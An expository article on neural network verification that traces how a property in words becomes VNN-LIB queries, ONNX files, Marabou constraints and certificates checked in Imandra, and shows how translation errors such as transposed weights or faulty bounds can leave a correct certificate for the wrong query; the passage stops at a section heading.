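# What a checked proof about a neural network certifies: specification languages, network files and verifier queries

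## The steps between a property in words and a checked proof

Neural network verification seeks to prove mathematically that a trained network behaves as required for every input in a stated range, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tries. Researchers have verified networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions, classify images and steer vehicles. Since 2020, an annual competition has compared verification programs, some of which now also produce proofs that a separate, simpler program can check.

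A checked proof about a neural network applies to a list of numerical constraints. An engineer's requirement starts as a sentence, such as "the car never leaves the road", and people and programs convert it through several languages and file formats into that list. If one conversion is wrong, the proof may be flawless but apply to a different requirement.

### Networks, properties and queries

Mathematically, a neural network is a function f that takes a vector of m real numbers and returns a vector of n real numbers: f: ℝᵐ → ℝⁿ. A *property* is a statement about its behaviour on a whole set of inputs. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give the usual form:

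for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x)).

The precondition P defines which inputs the property covers, and the postcondition Q defines which outputs are acceptable. Most verifiers take both as linear inequalities.

*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example, adapted from an older verification problem. A car drives along a straight road six metres wide in a shifting crosswind. At each time step, a network receives the current and previous readings of a noisy position sensor, x₀ and x₁, in metres from the centre of the road, and returns f(x₀, x₁), a change in the car's sideways velocity. The property is that whenever both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25, f(x₀, x₁) + 2x₀ − x₁ lies strictly between −1.25 and 1.25.

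Verifiers establish a "for all" statement by looking for an exception to it. The *query* is therefore the negation of the property:

P(x) and not Q(f(x)).

For the car, a solution would be a pair of readings within the permitted range for which the quantity is at least 1.25 or at most −1.25. If a query has a solution, it is *satisfiable*, and the solution is a counterexample that shows the property fails. Otherwise the query is *unsatisfiable*, and the property holds, provided that the query encodes it correctly.

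### Verifiers, certificates and proof checkers

A *verifier* is a program that decides whether a query has a solution. The verifier Marabou treats the weighted sums inside a network as linear equations. Many networks also contain ReLU units, which return their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. If the linear equations alone do not settle the query, Marabou splits it into the two cases of a ReLU and tries each. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of units, so developers optimise verifiers heavily for speed. The resulting programs are large, and most of them calculate in rounded floating-point numbers. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) warn in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* that verifiers may contain bugs that make their answers wrong.

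Proving a whole verifier correct would be close to infeasible, according to *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues). Developers of general-purpose logic solvers had already faced this difficulty, so they made the solver supply evidence for each answer and used a different program to check it. If a query is satisfiable, the solution is sufficient evidence, because anyone can evaluate the network on it. Unsatisfiability is harder to document because the evidence has to rule out every input. Even a small network may need a very large proof, according to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025). Such evidence is called a *certificate*, and the program that checks it against the query is a *proof checker*. According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*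 (Komendantskaya, 2025), this arrangement is worthwhile only if the checker is much simpler than the verifier and there are strong guarantees that the checker's code is correct.

Those guarantees can come from a *proof assistant*, such as Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL, Imandra or Lean, in which people state definitions and theorems and a machine checks every inference. Desmartin and colleagues wrote a checker for Marabou's certificates in Imandra and proved there that whenever it accepts a certificate, the constraints have no solution. Proof assistants are much less suited to verifying the networks themselves. Daggitt and colleagues wrote that the largest network anyone had verified entirely inside a proof assistant had a few hundred neurons, compared with millions for specialised verifiers.

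The *trusted base* of a result is all the software and files that must be right for the result to hold and that nothing in the process checks. If Marabou returns "unsatisfiable" without a certificate, the trusted base includes all of Marabou. With a certificate, it includes the proof checker instead of Marabou's search procedure. If the checker has also been proved correct in Imandra, Imandra takes the checker's place, but the programs that wrote the constraints are still in the trusted base.

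### The chain from intention to theorem

Between the engineer's sentence and a theorem about a working system there are typically six stages.

1. **Intention.** What people want, in words: the car stays on the road.
2. **Specification.** A formal statement of what the network must do, preferably in metres and seconds. Engineers can write it in a specification language such as Vehicle or CAISAR; many write it only on paper.
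3. **VNN-LIB text and ONNX file.** VNN-LIB is the common text format for queries, and ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) is the common file format for trained networks. The two files define a problem only in combination.
4. **Internal constraints.** The verifier reads both files and builds its own representation. In Marabou this consists of a matrix of linear equations, an upper and a lower bound for each variable, and a list of ReLU constraints.
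5. **Certificate.** Evidence that the internal constraints have no solution.
6. **Theorem about a larger system.** A proof, normally in a proof assistant, that takes the verified property of the network as a premise.

An engineer turns the intended property into a specification. A compiler, or the engineer by hand, translates the specification into VNN-LIB text, and an export program converts the trained network from its original framework into an ONNX file. The verifier's parser turns both files into internal constraints. The proof checker checks the certificate only against those constraints, so its guarantee doesn't cover the steps that produced them.

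The text at the third stage is short enough to read. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, print an example in version 1.0 of the format for a network with ten inputs. Cut down to two inputs, it has three lines:

```
(assert (and (<= 0.0 X0) (<= X0 0.0)))
(assert (and (<= 0.0 X1) (<= X1 0.0)))
(assert (<= Y0 Y1))
```

The operator comes before its arguments, so `(<= 0.0 X0)` means 0 ≤ X0. By convention, names beginning with X are the network's inputs and names beginning with Y are its outputs. The first two lines fix both inputs at zero, and the last line describes the bad case, in which output 0 does not exceed output 1. If the query is unsatisfiable, output 0 exceeds output 1 at that input. The function f is not in the text. The user gives it to the verifier in a separate ONNX file, so the same three lines pose a different problem when the file changes. VNN-LIB 1.0 also lacks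 a formal semantics, so, as Roy and colleagues observe, nobody can prove that a program that generates these queries generates the right ones.

The format cannot express "for all", so the author or an upstream tool must negate the property. Suppose an author wants output 0 to exceed output 1, forgets to negate, and ends the query with `(assert (>= Y0 Y1))`. A network that behaves correctly then produces a "counterexample", and anyone who looks at it will see the mistake. A network whose output 0 is always smaller than its output 1 violates the property but produces "unsatisfiable". The verifier reports success, and a certificate for that answer would pass any correct checker. This is a *silent encoding error*, a mistake in translation that changes the query without causing any tool to report a fault.

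### Three lemmas

In a real system, the network f is one component of a larger program. The program works in problem space, with quantities such as metres, switch positions or images, while the network works in network space, with vectors of scaled, unitless numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues therefore put a conversion on each side of the network. An embedding function e turns a problem-space object into an input vector, and an unembedding function u turns the output vector back into a problem-space object. The rest of the program, s, uses the composed function u ∘ f ∘ e, so the complete program is s(u ∘ f ∘ e).

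The aim is to prove a property Ψ of the complete program. The decomposition introduces two intermediate properties, Φ for the network together with its conversions and Ξ for the bare network, and divides the work into three lemmas:

- **Network lemma:** Ξ(f).
- **Linking lemma:** for every function g, Ξ(g) implies Φ(u ∘ g ∘ e).
- **System lemma:** for every function h, Φ(h) implies Ψ(s(h)).

With g = f, the linking lemma gives Φ(u ∘ f ∘ e). With h = u ∘ f ∘ e, the system lemma then gives Ψ(s(u ∘ f ∘ e)).

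Komendantskaya assigns a tool to each. Automatic verifiers such as Marabou, α,β-CROWN or PyRAT handle the network lemma, the only one of the three to which their certificates apply. The system lemma goes to a proof assistant such as Agda, because it needs general mathematics and does not mention the trained network.

The car shows what the system lemma involves. In the model that Daggitt and colleagues formalised in Agda, the wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step and the sensor is wrong by at most 0.25. The car's position at each step is its previous position plus its velocity plus the wind speed. Write δ for the quantity f(x₀, x₁) + 2x₀ − x₁. When one substitutes the controller's output into the equations of motion, the old positions and velocities cancel, and what remains is

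next position = (change in wind) − 2 × (current sensor error) + (previous sensor error) + δ.

The terms on the right have sizes of at most 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and δ has a size of less than 1.25. The next position is therefore less than 3 metres from the centre, so the car is still on the road, which ends at 3 metres. The next sensor reading is then within 3.25, so the precondition holds again, and by induction the car stays on the road forever. A bound looser than 1.25 in the network's property would break this argument, because the four bounds add up to exactly 3.

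No existing kind of tool is well suited to proving the linking lemma. Automatic verifiers cannot reason about discrete quantities or about arbitrary computations inside e and u. In a proof assistant, the user would have to write out Ξ and reason about it by hand, although it refers to uninterpretable numbers and may involve tens of thousands of inputs. Daggitt and colleagues call this lack of a practical method the *embedding gap*. They designed Vehicle to close it. The user states Φ, e and u in problem space, and a compiler derives the queries that make up Ξ.

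The lemmas also have to be joined. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, know of only one earlier attempt to combine a verifier's result with a proof about the surrounding system in this way, and that was done with pen and paper. Vehicle automates this step but adds its own compiler to the proof assistant's trusted base. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that the compiler and the proof assistant might give the same specification different meanings. They consider the risk low because the Vehicle language is so small, which is reasonable but doesn't prove that the meanings agree.

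### Sound translation

A translation from specifications to queries is *sound* if the original property holds whenever all the queries it produces are unsatisfiable. Equivalently, whenever the property fails, at least one query has a solution. It is enough that every situation that violates the property corresponds to a solution of some query.

A query may be stricter than the property it encodes, but not looser. Suppose that someone encodes the car's property with a bound of 1.0 instead of 1.25. The set of bad cases grows, so the verifier returns a counterexample for a network whose δ reaches 1.1, even though that network would keep the car on the road. The spurious counterexample wastes someone's time, but an "unsatisfiable" answer to the stricter query would still imply the original property. With a bound of 1.5, the set of bad cases shrinks. Even after an "unsatisfiable" answer, a single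 step could take the car almost 3.25 metres from the centre of a road that ends at 3. The next sensor reading could then exceed 3.25, outside the range that the property covers, so the induction fails and the answer guarantees nothing about later steps. The verifier has made no mistake, but its answer does not show that the car is safe. A query that swaps the current and previous sensor readings in the output constraint can err either way, because its set of bad cases includes some harmless situations and leaves out some dangerous ones.

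Tool builders sometimes enlarge the set of bad cases on purpose. Cordeiro and colleagues describe an input with two possible values, "Yes" and "No", which the network receives as 0.0 and 1.0. An exact query would contain the disjunction "x = 0 or x = 1", but each disjunction greatly increases the computation needed for verification, so the common practice is to write 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 instead. The verifier may then return a counterexample at x = 0.97, which matches neither answer. The translation is still sound, because the interval contains both valid values.

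Vehicle's compiler is meant to be more than sound. It should produce queries that have no solution if and only if the network satisfies the specification, which also rules out spurious counterexamples. Neither soundness nor this stronger standard ensures that the specification matches what its writer intended, so a wrong bound in the specification carries over into the queries.

### What a counterexample tests, and what "unsatisfiable" leaves untested

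A counterexample is much easier to check than a claim that none exists. When a verifier returns one, the engineer can convert it back into problem space, run the original network on it in the original software, and see whether the output violates the original property. Vehicle does the conversion automatically. This check doesn't use the VNN-LIB text, the ONNX file, the parser or the search, so if an error in any of them caused a false alarm, the counterexample will fail to reproduce.

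The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) uses a shorter version of this test. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, explain that the organisers generally do not know the right answers in advance. When tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation must prove it with a counterexample. The organisers run the ONNX file on the counterexample's input with a standard program, onnxruntime, and accept the claim if and only if the result satisfies the query. This tests everything from the two files onward, but not whether the files express what their author meant.

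Replay has limits because rounding differs between machines. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that violated a specification on one kind of hardware and not on another, so they scored the competition twice. They counted 62 incorrect or unsupported results in the regular track with no tolerance, and 495 with a tolerance of one millionth, which admits more counterexamples. Each of the five tools affected lost as many credited "unsatisfiable" answers as it gained errors, 433 in all. Those answers may not all be wrong, because a near miss within the tolerance does not strictly violate the specification. But the organisers had no direct way to check them, because under the competition's rules an "unsatisfiable" answer is questioned only when another tool finds a counterexample.

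An "unsatisfiable" answer gives an engineer no counterexample to replay. Running a second verifier can help catch bugs in the search, but it reads the same VNN-LIB text and ONNX file, so its agreement is no evidence that those are right. Testing the original network against the original property can expose a false "verified" if a test happens to hit a bad case, but it can never confirm a true one. A certificate solves part of this problem, and the competition's organisers name mandatory proofs of unsatisfiability as a longer-term goal. But a certificate establishes only that the verifier's internal constraints have no solution. The theorem that Desmartin and colleagues proved in Imandra is about a matrix, two vectors of bounds and a list of ReLU constraints. As future work, they list extending it through a certified compiler to specifications in a language such as Vehicle.

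## Marabou's certificates: what the checker is given and what it proves

A Marabou certificate refutes a set of constraints in which the network appears only as coefficients and the property only as limits on some of the variables. The certificate therefore applies to the real network only if those coefficients and limits are correct. Isac, Barrett and colleagues introduced these certificates in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). To their knowledge, no neural network verifier at the time could supply evidence for an "unsatisfiable" answer.

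### The query as a matrix

Desmartin and colleagues, who wrote the Imandra checker, illustrate the system with a network that has two inputs, two ReLU units and one output. The first layer computes two weighted sums:

z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₂ − x₁.

The ReLU units return v₁ = ReLU(z₁) and v₂ = ReLU(z₂), and the output is y = −v₁ + 2v₂. The query is whether any inputs between 0 and 1 produce an output between 4 and 5.

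Marabou stores this query as a matrix A, a vector l of lower bounds, a vector u of upper bounds and a list C of ReLU constraints. With labels added, the matrix and the bounds are:

```
        x1  x2  z1  z2  v1  v2  a1  a2   y
row 1    2   1  -1   0   0   0   0   0   0
row 2   -1   1   0  -1   0   0   0   0   0
row 3    0   0   0   0  -1   2   0   0  -1
row 4    0   0  -1   0   1   0  -1   0   0
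row 5    0   0   0  -1   0   1   0  -1   0

l        0   0   0  -1   0   0   0   0   4
u        1   1   3   1   3   1   3   2   5
```

Each row holds the coefficients of an expression that must equal zero. Row 1, for example, means 2x₁ + x₂ − z₁ = 0. The list C contains v₁ = ReLU(z₁) and v₂ = ReLU(z₂). A solution assigns values to the nine variables that together satisfy all the rows, all the bounds and both ReLU constraints.

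Rows 4 and 5 define the auxiliary variables a₁ and a₂ as v₁ − z₁ and v₂ − z₂, the amount by which each unit's output exceeds its input. They let Marabou express either case of a ReLU by changing bounds, without adding an equation to the matrix.

The bounds on x₁, x₂ and y come from the query. Marabou computes the other bounds by propagating the input ranges through the network. For example, if x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, then 2x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 3. The column labels are only for the reader, since Marabou identifies variables by number.

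### How a proof tree rules out every solution

At any solution, the product of each row of A with the variables is zero, so any weighted sum of these products is also zero. If the bounds on the variables force such a sum to be negative, no solution exists. The list of weights, w, is a short proof that the linear part of the query is contradictory. Farkas' lemma, a classical theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that such a list exists whenever the linear part has no solution.

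Checking w takes little work and requires no search or division. The checker adds up the rows, replaces each variable with its upper bound if its coefficient is positive or its lower bound if its coefficient is negative, and confirms that the result is below zero.

If the linear part has solutions, Marabou splits the query on one of the ReLU units. In the inactive case, z ≤ 0 and v = 0. In the active case, z ≥ 0 and a = 0, so v = z. Marabou may split each case again on another unit, or divide the range of a single variable in two. The certificate records these splits as a tree, with a vector w at every leaf.

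The tree for the toy query has one split, on v₂. In the inactive leaf, the vector (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) selects row 3, which is 2v₂ − v₁ − y. Here v₂ is 0, v₁ is at least 0 and y is at least 4, so the expression is at most −4 and cannot be zero. In the active leaf v₂ can reach 1, and the same vector gives at most 2 − 0 − 4 = −2. (The bounds before the split already give −2, so the split serves only as an illustration.)

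Marabou obtains these vectors as a by-product of its search. Its linear solver uses the Simplex algorithm, which repeatedly adds multiples of rows to one another. Isac and colleagues modified the solver to keep two vectors for each variable that record the multiples of rows justifying its current lower and upper bounds. When a variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound, the difference between its two vectors is the w for that leaf. A run can tighten bounds many thousands of times, but the solver updates the same vectors each time, so their storage does not grow with the number of steps.

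Some bounds follow from a ReLU constraint but not from any combination of rows. For instance, if z₁ is at most 1, then v₁ is at most 1. The certificate records such a step as a lemma, with the name of the rule and a vector that justifies the bound on z₁. The checker accepts only rules from a list agreed in advance.

There is a theoretical reason not to expect every certificate to be small. A method that gave every unsatisfiable query a polynomial-size proof would show that NP = coNP, and whether the two are equal is a major open problem.

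Isac and colleagues tested their method on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Marabou answered "unsatisfiable" to 113 of 180 queries, and producing the proofs lengthened its running time by 5.7% on average. The certificates had more than 1.46 million leaves. The checker, a C++ program, rejected 77 of them, spread over 16 queries, probably because of rounding error. The researchers then gave those 77 leaves to cvc5, a general-purpose solver with more reliable arithmetic. It found each one unsatisfiable in under 20 seconds, so Marabou's answers were right despite the faulty evidence. The checker rejected that evidence, but it could not have detected a mistranslated query.

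### The checker proved correct in Imandra

Marabou's own C++ checker has not been proved correct, and it uses floating-point arithmetic. In *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues began to rewrite it in Imandra, which can both run a program and prove theorems about it. Imandra also uses arbitrary-precision real arithmetic, so rounding cannot make the new checker accept a bad vector.

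The team proved the checker correct in stages. By 2023 they had proved some of the linear algebra it relies on. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, proved the core of the argument and left full functional soundness for later. The final version, published in 2025, proves full functional soundness for every query (A, u, l, C) and every tree the checker accepts.

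The proof works by induction on the tree. At a leaf, Desmartin and colleagues use one direction of Farkas' lemma, that a valid w rules out a solution. They did not need the converse, that a suitable w exists whenever there is no solution. Without it, some correct answers might lack a certificate, but the checker would still never accept a wrong one. At a split, they proved that any solution of the parent query also satisfies the bounds of at least one child, so if neither child has a solution, the parent has none. The theorem assumes that the matrix and vectors have matching dimensions and that every ReLU split in the tree belongs to a constraint in C, which the checker tests.

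The theorem does not yet cover the lemmas that derive bounds from ReLU constraints. Desmartin and colleagues implemented the rules for these lemmas in Imandra but have not proved them sound, and they switched the lemmas off in Marabou for their evaluation. Marabou can solve small queries without these lemmas, but they are essential for larger ones. Activation functions that are not piecewise linear, such as the sigmoid, would be harder to cover, because Marabou approximates them and produces no proofs for that step.

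The Imandra checker is slow because it uses exact arithmetic and data structures chosen for ease of proof. The 2023 version took about 150 times as long as the C++ checker on ACAS Xu proofs, although it finished every example in under 40 minutes. In the 2024 evaluation on 90 queries, the C++ checker took about 0.05 seconds per proof and the Imandra checker took 106 seconds.

The 2025 evaluation used 276 queries about predicting collisions between vehicles and 180 about robot navigation, and left out proofs of 5 MB or more. Imandra took 24.64 seconds per proof on the first group and 26.72 on the second, compared with 0.003 and 0.03 seconds for the C++ checker. Both checkers accepted all 456 proofs. The earlier evaluation used different queries, so the fall from 106 to about 25 seconds per proof does not show that the program improved. Marabou took about five and a half seconds to solve each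 query, so checking a proof in Imandra took between four and five times as long as finding it. That is acceptable for a final safety case, but the networks had only 137 and 32 ReLU units.

In a 2025 paper on proof minimization, Isac and colleagues set out to shrink the certificates, whose size limits their use. During the verifier's search, *PICID* (2025) uses the proofs for clause learning, in which a solver records why a branch failed so that it can avoid similar branches. Both keep the same kind of query at the root of the tree.

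### Where the proof starts

The Imandra theorem holds for any A, u, l and C. In practice, they come from Marabou, which writes the certificate to a file in JSON, a common text format for structured data. This file contains the tree, the matrix, the bounds and the ReLU constraints, and the Imandra checker rebuilds all of them from it. The algorithm that Desmartin and colleagues published in 2024 takes the query that Marabou used as input. The checker therefore gets both the query and the evidence for the answer from Marabou, the program whose result it is checking.

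As Isac and colleagues described it, the checker first reads the initial query and confirms that it agrees with the constraints at the root of the tree. This would catch a tree that belongs to a different query, but Marabou built both sets of constraints. Nothing in the certificate ties them to an ONNX file or a VNN-LIB text, and the checker reads neither. Adding the name or a digital fingerprint of each file would help with record-keeping, but it would not show that the matrix represents the network in the ONNX file.

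Between parsing the two files and starting the proof, Marabou also runs a preprocessor that rewrites the constraints. It adds the auxiliary variables, tightens bounds by propagating them through all the constraints, and drops any ReLU constraint whose case the bounds already settle. It also merges variables that it finds to be equal, eliminates constants and renumbers the remaining variables. Marabou then sets up the matrix and starts the search that the certificate records. Isac and colleagues state that their proof-production method does not support preprocessing.

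Some answers therefore have no certificate. In the 2025 evaluation of the Imandra checker, preprocessing alone settled some queries, and Marabou produced no proof for them.

Another is that an error in preprocessing can corrupt the query without invalidating the certificate. This can easily happen with the bounds, because the checker takes u and l as given, including the values that Marabou calculated. The toy network can produce an output of −1 or less, since the inputs (1, 1) give v₁ = 3, v₂ = 0 and y = −3. But suppose a faulty propagation step lowers the upper bound on v₁ from 3 to 0.5. Multiplying row 3 by −1 gives v₁ − 2v₂ + y, which is now at most 0.5 − 0 − 1 = −0.5 when y is at most −1. A certificate with a single leaf then shows that the query with the wrong bound has no solution, and the checker correctly accepts it. A stricter checker could recalculate every bound from the input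 ranges, but the theorem proved in Imandra does not require this.

### A false property with a correct certificate

An error in the parser can have the same effect even if every later step is correct. For example, the property that y is at least −1 for all inputs between 0 and 1 is false, since y = −3 at (1, 1). The exact negation is y < −1, but Marabou's bounds include their endpoints, so the query uses y ≤ −1. The resulting check is slightly stricter than necessary and therefore sound. The query is satisfiable for the real network, so a verifier should return a counterexample.

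The weights of the first layer form a 2×2 matrix, with rows (2, 1) and (−1, 1). A parser that transposes this matrix, reading its columns as rows, builds a different network:

z₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ and z₂ = x₁ + x₂.

The output formula is still y = −v₁ + 2v₂. Only rows 1 and 2 of the matrix A change, along with the bounds that Marabou derives from them.

The linear part of the new query has a solution at x₁ = x₂ = 0, with v₁ = 1, v₂ = 0 and y = −1. This solution violates v₁ = ReLU(z₁), because z₁ is 0 there and v₁ should be 0 too. A split on v₁ removes this solution.

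If v₁ is inactive, v₁ = 0, so y = 2v₂. A ReLU output is never negative, so y cannot be −1 or less.

If v₁ is active, v₁ = 2x₁ − x₂. The second unit receives x₁ + x₂, which is never negative for these inputs, so v₂ = x₁ + x₂. Substituting both gives

y = −(2x₁ − x₂) + 2(x₁ + x₂) = 3x₂,

which is again at least 0. The certificate contains one vector for each case:

| Case of v₁ | Bounds added by the split | Vector w | Sum of the rows | Largest possible value |
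|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | z₁ ≤ 0, v₁ = 0 | (0, 0, −1, 0, 0) | y + v₁ − 2v₂ | −1 |
| Active | z₁ ≥ 0, a₁ = 0 | (1, −2, −1, −1, 2) | y + a₁ − 3x₂ − 2a₂ | −1 |

In the second case, a₂ is never negative, so the vector also covers both possibilities for v₂ and the tree needs no further split. Both totals are below zero, so both leaves are contradictory and the certificate is correct. The Imandra checker would accept it, and the theorem about the checker would hold. The query has no solution, but the network in the file violates the property. At (1, 1) it returns −3, while the network in the query returns 3.

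A check on dimensions would not reveal the mistake, because a 2×2 matrix is still 2×2 after transposition and A still has five rows and nine columns. Transposing a non-square matrix would usually produce layers that do not fit together, and the parser would stop with an error. But the matrix between two successive layers of the same width is square, so transposing it would not cause this error. How weights get transposed or reordered in practice depends on ONNX's operators and on the programs that convert networks to the format.

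Testing, which is not part of checking a certificate, has a better chance of finding this error. An engineer can run the original network on an input and substitute the values it computes into the rows of A. At (1, 1), the original network has z₁ = 3, but row 1 of the faulty query requires z₁ = 1. A test at (0, 0) would miss the error because both networks return 0 and all their internal values agree. A second verifier with its own parser could also expose the error by returning the counterexample (1, 1).

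Marabou might not produce a certificate for so small a query. Propagating the bound y ≤ −1 backwards and forwards through the faulty network is enough to produce a contradiction, so preprocessing could return the same false "unsatisfiable" without a certificate to check.

### Certifying a simplification of the network

For one kind of translation, abstraction, researchers have designed a certificate that covers the translation itself. To handle large networks, some verifiers replace the network with a smaller, *abstract* one that allows every output of the original and usually some others. If the abstract network satisfies the property being checked, so does the original. If it doesn't, the counterexample may be spurious, and the verifier repeats the check with a more detailed abstraction.

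The tools that produced proofs did not support this technique, because a proof about the small network does not by itself apply to the large one. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* supplies the missing link. Write f for the original network and g for the abstract one. The proposed certificate has two parts:

- a proof that the query is unsatisfiable for g;
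- a proof that if the query is unsatisfiable for g, it is unsatisfiable for f.

The two parts together imply that the query is unsatisfiable for f. Marabou can produce the first part. The second depends on how the abstraction works, and the paper develops it for CORA, a MATLAB toolbox that merges neurons with similar ranges.

CORA removes the merged neurons and adds an interval to the constant terms of the next layer, wide enough to contain anything those neurons could have contributed. The toy network shows the idea, with a single neuron removed. In the original query v₂ lies between 0 and 1, and it enters the output with a weight of 2, so it contributes between 0 and 2. Removing it leaves

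y = −v₁ + b, for some b between 0 and 2.

For every input, the original output is one of the values this formula allows. Since v₁ is never negative, y cannot exceed 2. The query for an output between 4 and 5 is therefore unsatisfiable for the smaller network, and hence for the full one.

The second part of the certificate justifies such replacements layer by layer. Its checker receives the original query and the abstract network, and confirms that the remaining weights are unchanged and that each added interval equals the removed neurons' ranges multiplied by their outgoing weights. The checker can use exact arithmetic and does not have to decide which neurons to merge. To limit computation, the proposed procedure produces proofs only after a verifier has found the abstract query unsatisfiable. Since the abstract network has fewer neurons, the whole certificate should be smaller than a direct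 proof about f.

Marabou needs ordinary linear constraints, so the abstract network must be translated once more. An equation whose constant term lies in an interval becomes either a pair of inequalities or an equation with an extra bounded input variable. The paper's example of this translation appears to contain a slip. Merging three neurons gives an interval from −0.55 to −0.45, but the constraints printed for Marabou use −0.05 and 0.45, which the paper elsewhere gives as bounds on the neuron's output. If a program made the same substitution, the two parts of the certificate would describe different abstract networks, and their conclusions could not be combined. A checker for the whole certificate must therefore check each part and also compare Marabou's constraints with the abstract network.

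Even with that comparison, the guarantee applies only to f, the full network as weight matrices that the verifier has already loaded. If the parser has transposed the first layer, CORA simplifies the wrong network, and the checker correctly confirms that the simplification covers that network. The method is also still a design, and the 2025 paper leaves its implementation and evaluation to future work. A similar proof could in principle connect f to the ONNX file, but it would need a mathematical definition of the function that the file represents.

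## ONNX network files: undefined operators, converters and parsers

ONNX's documentation describes many operations only in informal English, so it does not fully specify which function a file represents. An exporter can also introduce mistakes when it writes the file, as can a verifier's parser when it reads the file.

### What an ONNX file contains

The ONNX specification defines a *model* as a graph and some information about how to read it. Each node of the graph applies an *operator*, such as a matrix multiplication or a ReLU, to one or more *tensors*, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions. A node refers to its inputs and outputs by name, so an output of one node can be an input to another. Because the graph has no cycles, a program can evaluate the nodes in order. The trained weights are in a list of named tensors called *initializers*. A node's fixed settings, such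 as the step size of a convolution, are its *attributes*.

The file also gives the version of the operator set, or *opset*, that defines its operators. Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues (2023), in *Interoperability in Deep Learning*, counted 18 opsets, with 149 operators added and 217 updates to existing ones. The same operator name can therefore mean different things in different files, so a parser has to check the opset before it interprets a node. According to *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), ONNX defines 193 operators, and CAISAR's own network format supports a subset of opset 13. A tool will normally stop with an error when it meets an operator it does not support, but it may give no warning if it applies an old rule to a newer version of an operator.

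If an initializer in an ONNX file, such as a weight tensor, has the same name as a graph input, its value is only a default, and the program that runs the network may let a caller replace it after verification. If a verifier treats such weights as constants, its proof does not cover runs that use different values.

### A fully connected layer

The first layer of the toy network from the previous section computes z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₂ − x₁. PyTorch stores the weights of such a layer as a matrix W with one row per output, here (2, 1) and (−1, 1). It then computes xWᵀ + b, where x is a row vector and b is the bias. Keras, another training framework, stores the transpose of W.

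ONNX has a general operator for such layers, called Gemm. In version 13, ONNX's *Gemm* page defines the result as

Y = alpha · A′ · B′ + beta · C,

where A′ is A, or its transpose if the attribute transA is non-zero, and transB does the same for B. An exporter from PyTorch can copy W into B unchanged and set transB to 1, or it can transpose W itself and leave transB at 0. If it does neither, or if the verifier's parser ignores transB, the result is xW, the transposed layer from the previous section's false proof.

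The newer wording of ONNX's *Gemm* page lets A have one or more dimensions. A non-zero transA swaps only the last two axes, and has no effect if A has only one axis. A parser that reverses the order of all the axes would therefore be wrong for some tensors with more than two dimensions, although it would be right for every matrix.

*Broadcasting*, in which an operator stretches a small tensor to match a larger one, can cause errors in adding the bias. Gemm stretches only C, so it rejects a bias that does not fit the result. But an exporter can write the layer as a matrix multiplication followed by Add, which can stretch either argument. If the bias is a column of two numbers instead of a row, Add stretches both the bias and the 1×2 result to make a 2×2 tensor, and later nodes may treat its two rows as two separate inputs to the network.

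After reading the node, the verifier writes one equation for each output, such as z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ + b₁. The equations contain no record of transB, alpha, beta or the original shape of the bias.

### A convolution

A convolution slides a small tensor of weights, the *filter*, along its input and computes a weighted sum at each position. Take an input of four numbers and the filter (1, −1). The filter fits in only three places, so to get four outputs one must add a zero at one end. The attribute auto_pad determines which end:

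| auto_pad | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ | z₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAME_UPPER (zero at the end) | x₁ − x₂ | x₂ − x₃ | x₃ − x₄ | x₄ |
| SAME_LOWER (zero at the beginning) | −x₁ | x₁ − x₂ | x₂ − x₃ | x₃ − x₄ |

A verifier turns each cell into a linear equation. Both settings produce four outputs, so a parser that confuses them still builds a network with matching dimensions.

The rule for the amount of padding has also changed. In version 1, ONNX's *Conv* page required the output to be the same size as the input. In version 22, the output size is the input size divided by the step size, rounded up. For an input of five numbers and a step of two, the first rule, taken literally, gives five outputs and the second gives three.

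Images add the problem of axis order. ONNX and PyTorch put the colour channels before the pixel positions, whereas TensorFlow normally puts them last. Suppose an image has two pixels, with red values r₁ and r₂ and green values g₁ and g₂. Before a fully connected layer, the network flattens the image into a vector, which is (r₁, r₂, g₁, g₂) with channels first and (r₁, g₁, r₂, g₂) with channels last. If the layer has weights (1, 1, 0, 0), it adds the two red values with channels first, but the red and green values of the first pixel with channels last. Both vectors have length four, so checking the dimensions again does not catch the mistake. A wrong order can also affect the query, because it refers to inputs by number.

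Many image networks follow each convolution with *batch normalisation*, which rescales a value z to γ(z − μ)/s + β. After training, γ, μ, s and β are constants, so an exporter or optimiser can fold the two steps into a single convolution. If the original convolution computes w·x + b, the new one has weights γw/s and bias γ(b − μ)/s + β. The folding is exact in real arithmetic, but only if the normalisation comes directly after the convolution.

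If the normalisation comes first and the convolution pads its input with zeros, folding can give wrong results at the edge. Suppose the normalisation adds a constant c to every input, the filter is again (1, −1), and the convolution pads the end of its input with one zero. The constant cancels in the first three outputs, but the fourth is x₄ + c, because the zero is added after the normalisation and so does not include c. A single bias for the whole convolution cannot add c to the fourth output alone.

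### Operators without a formal definition

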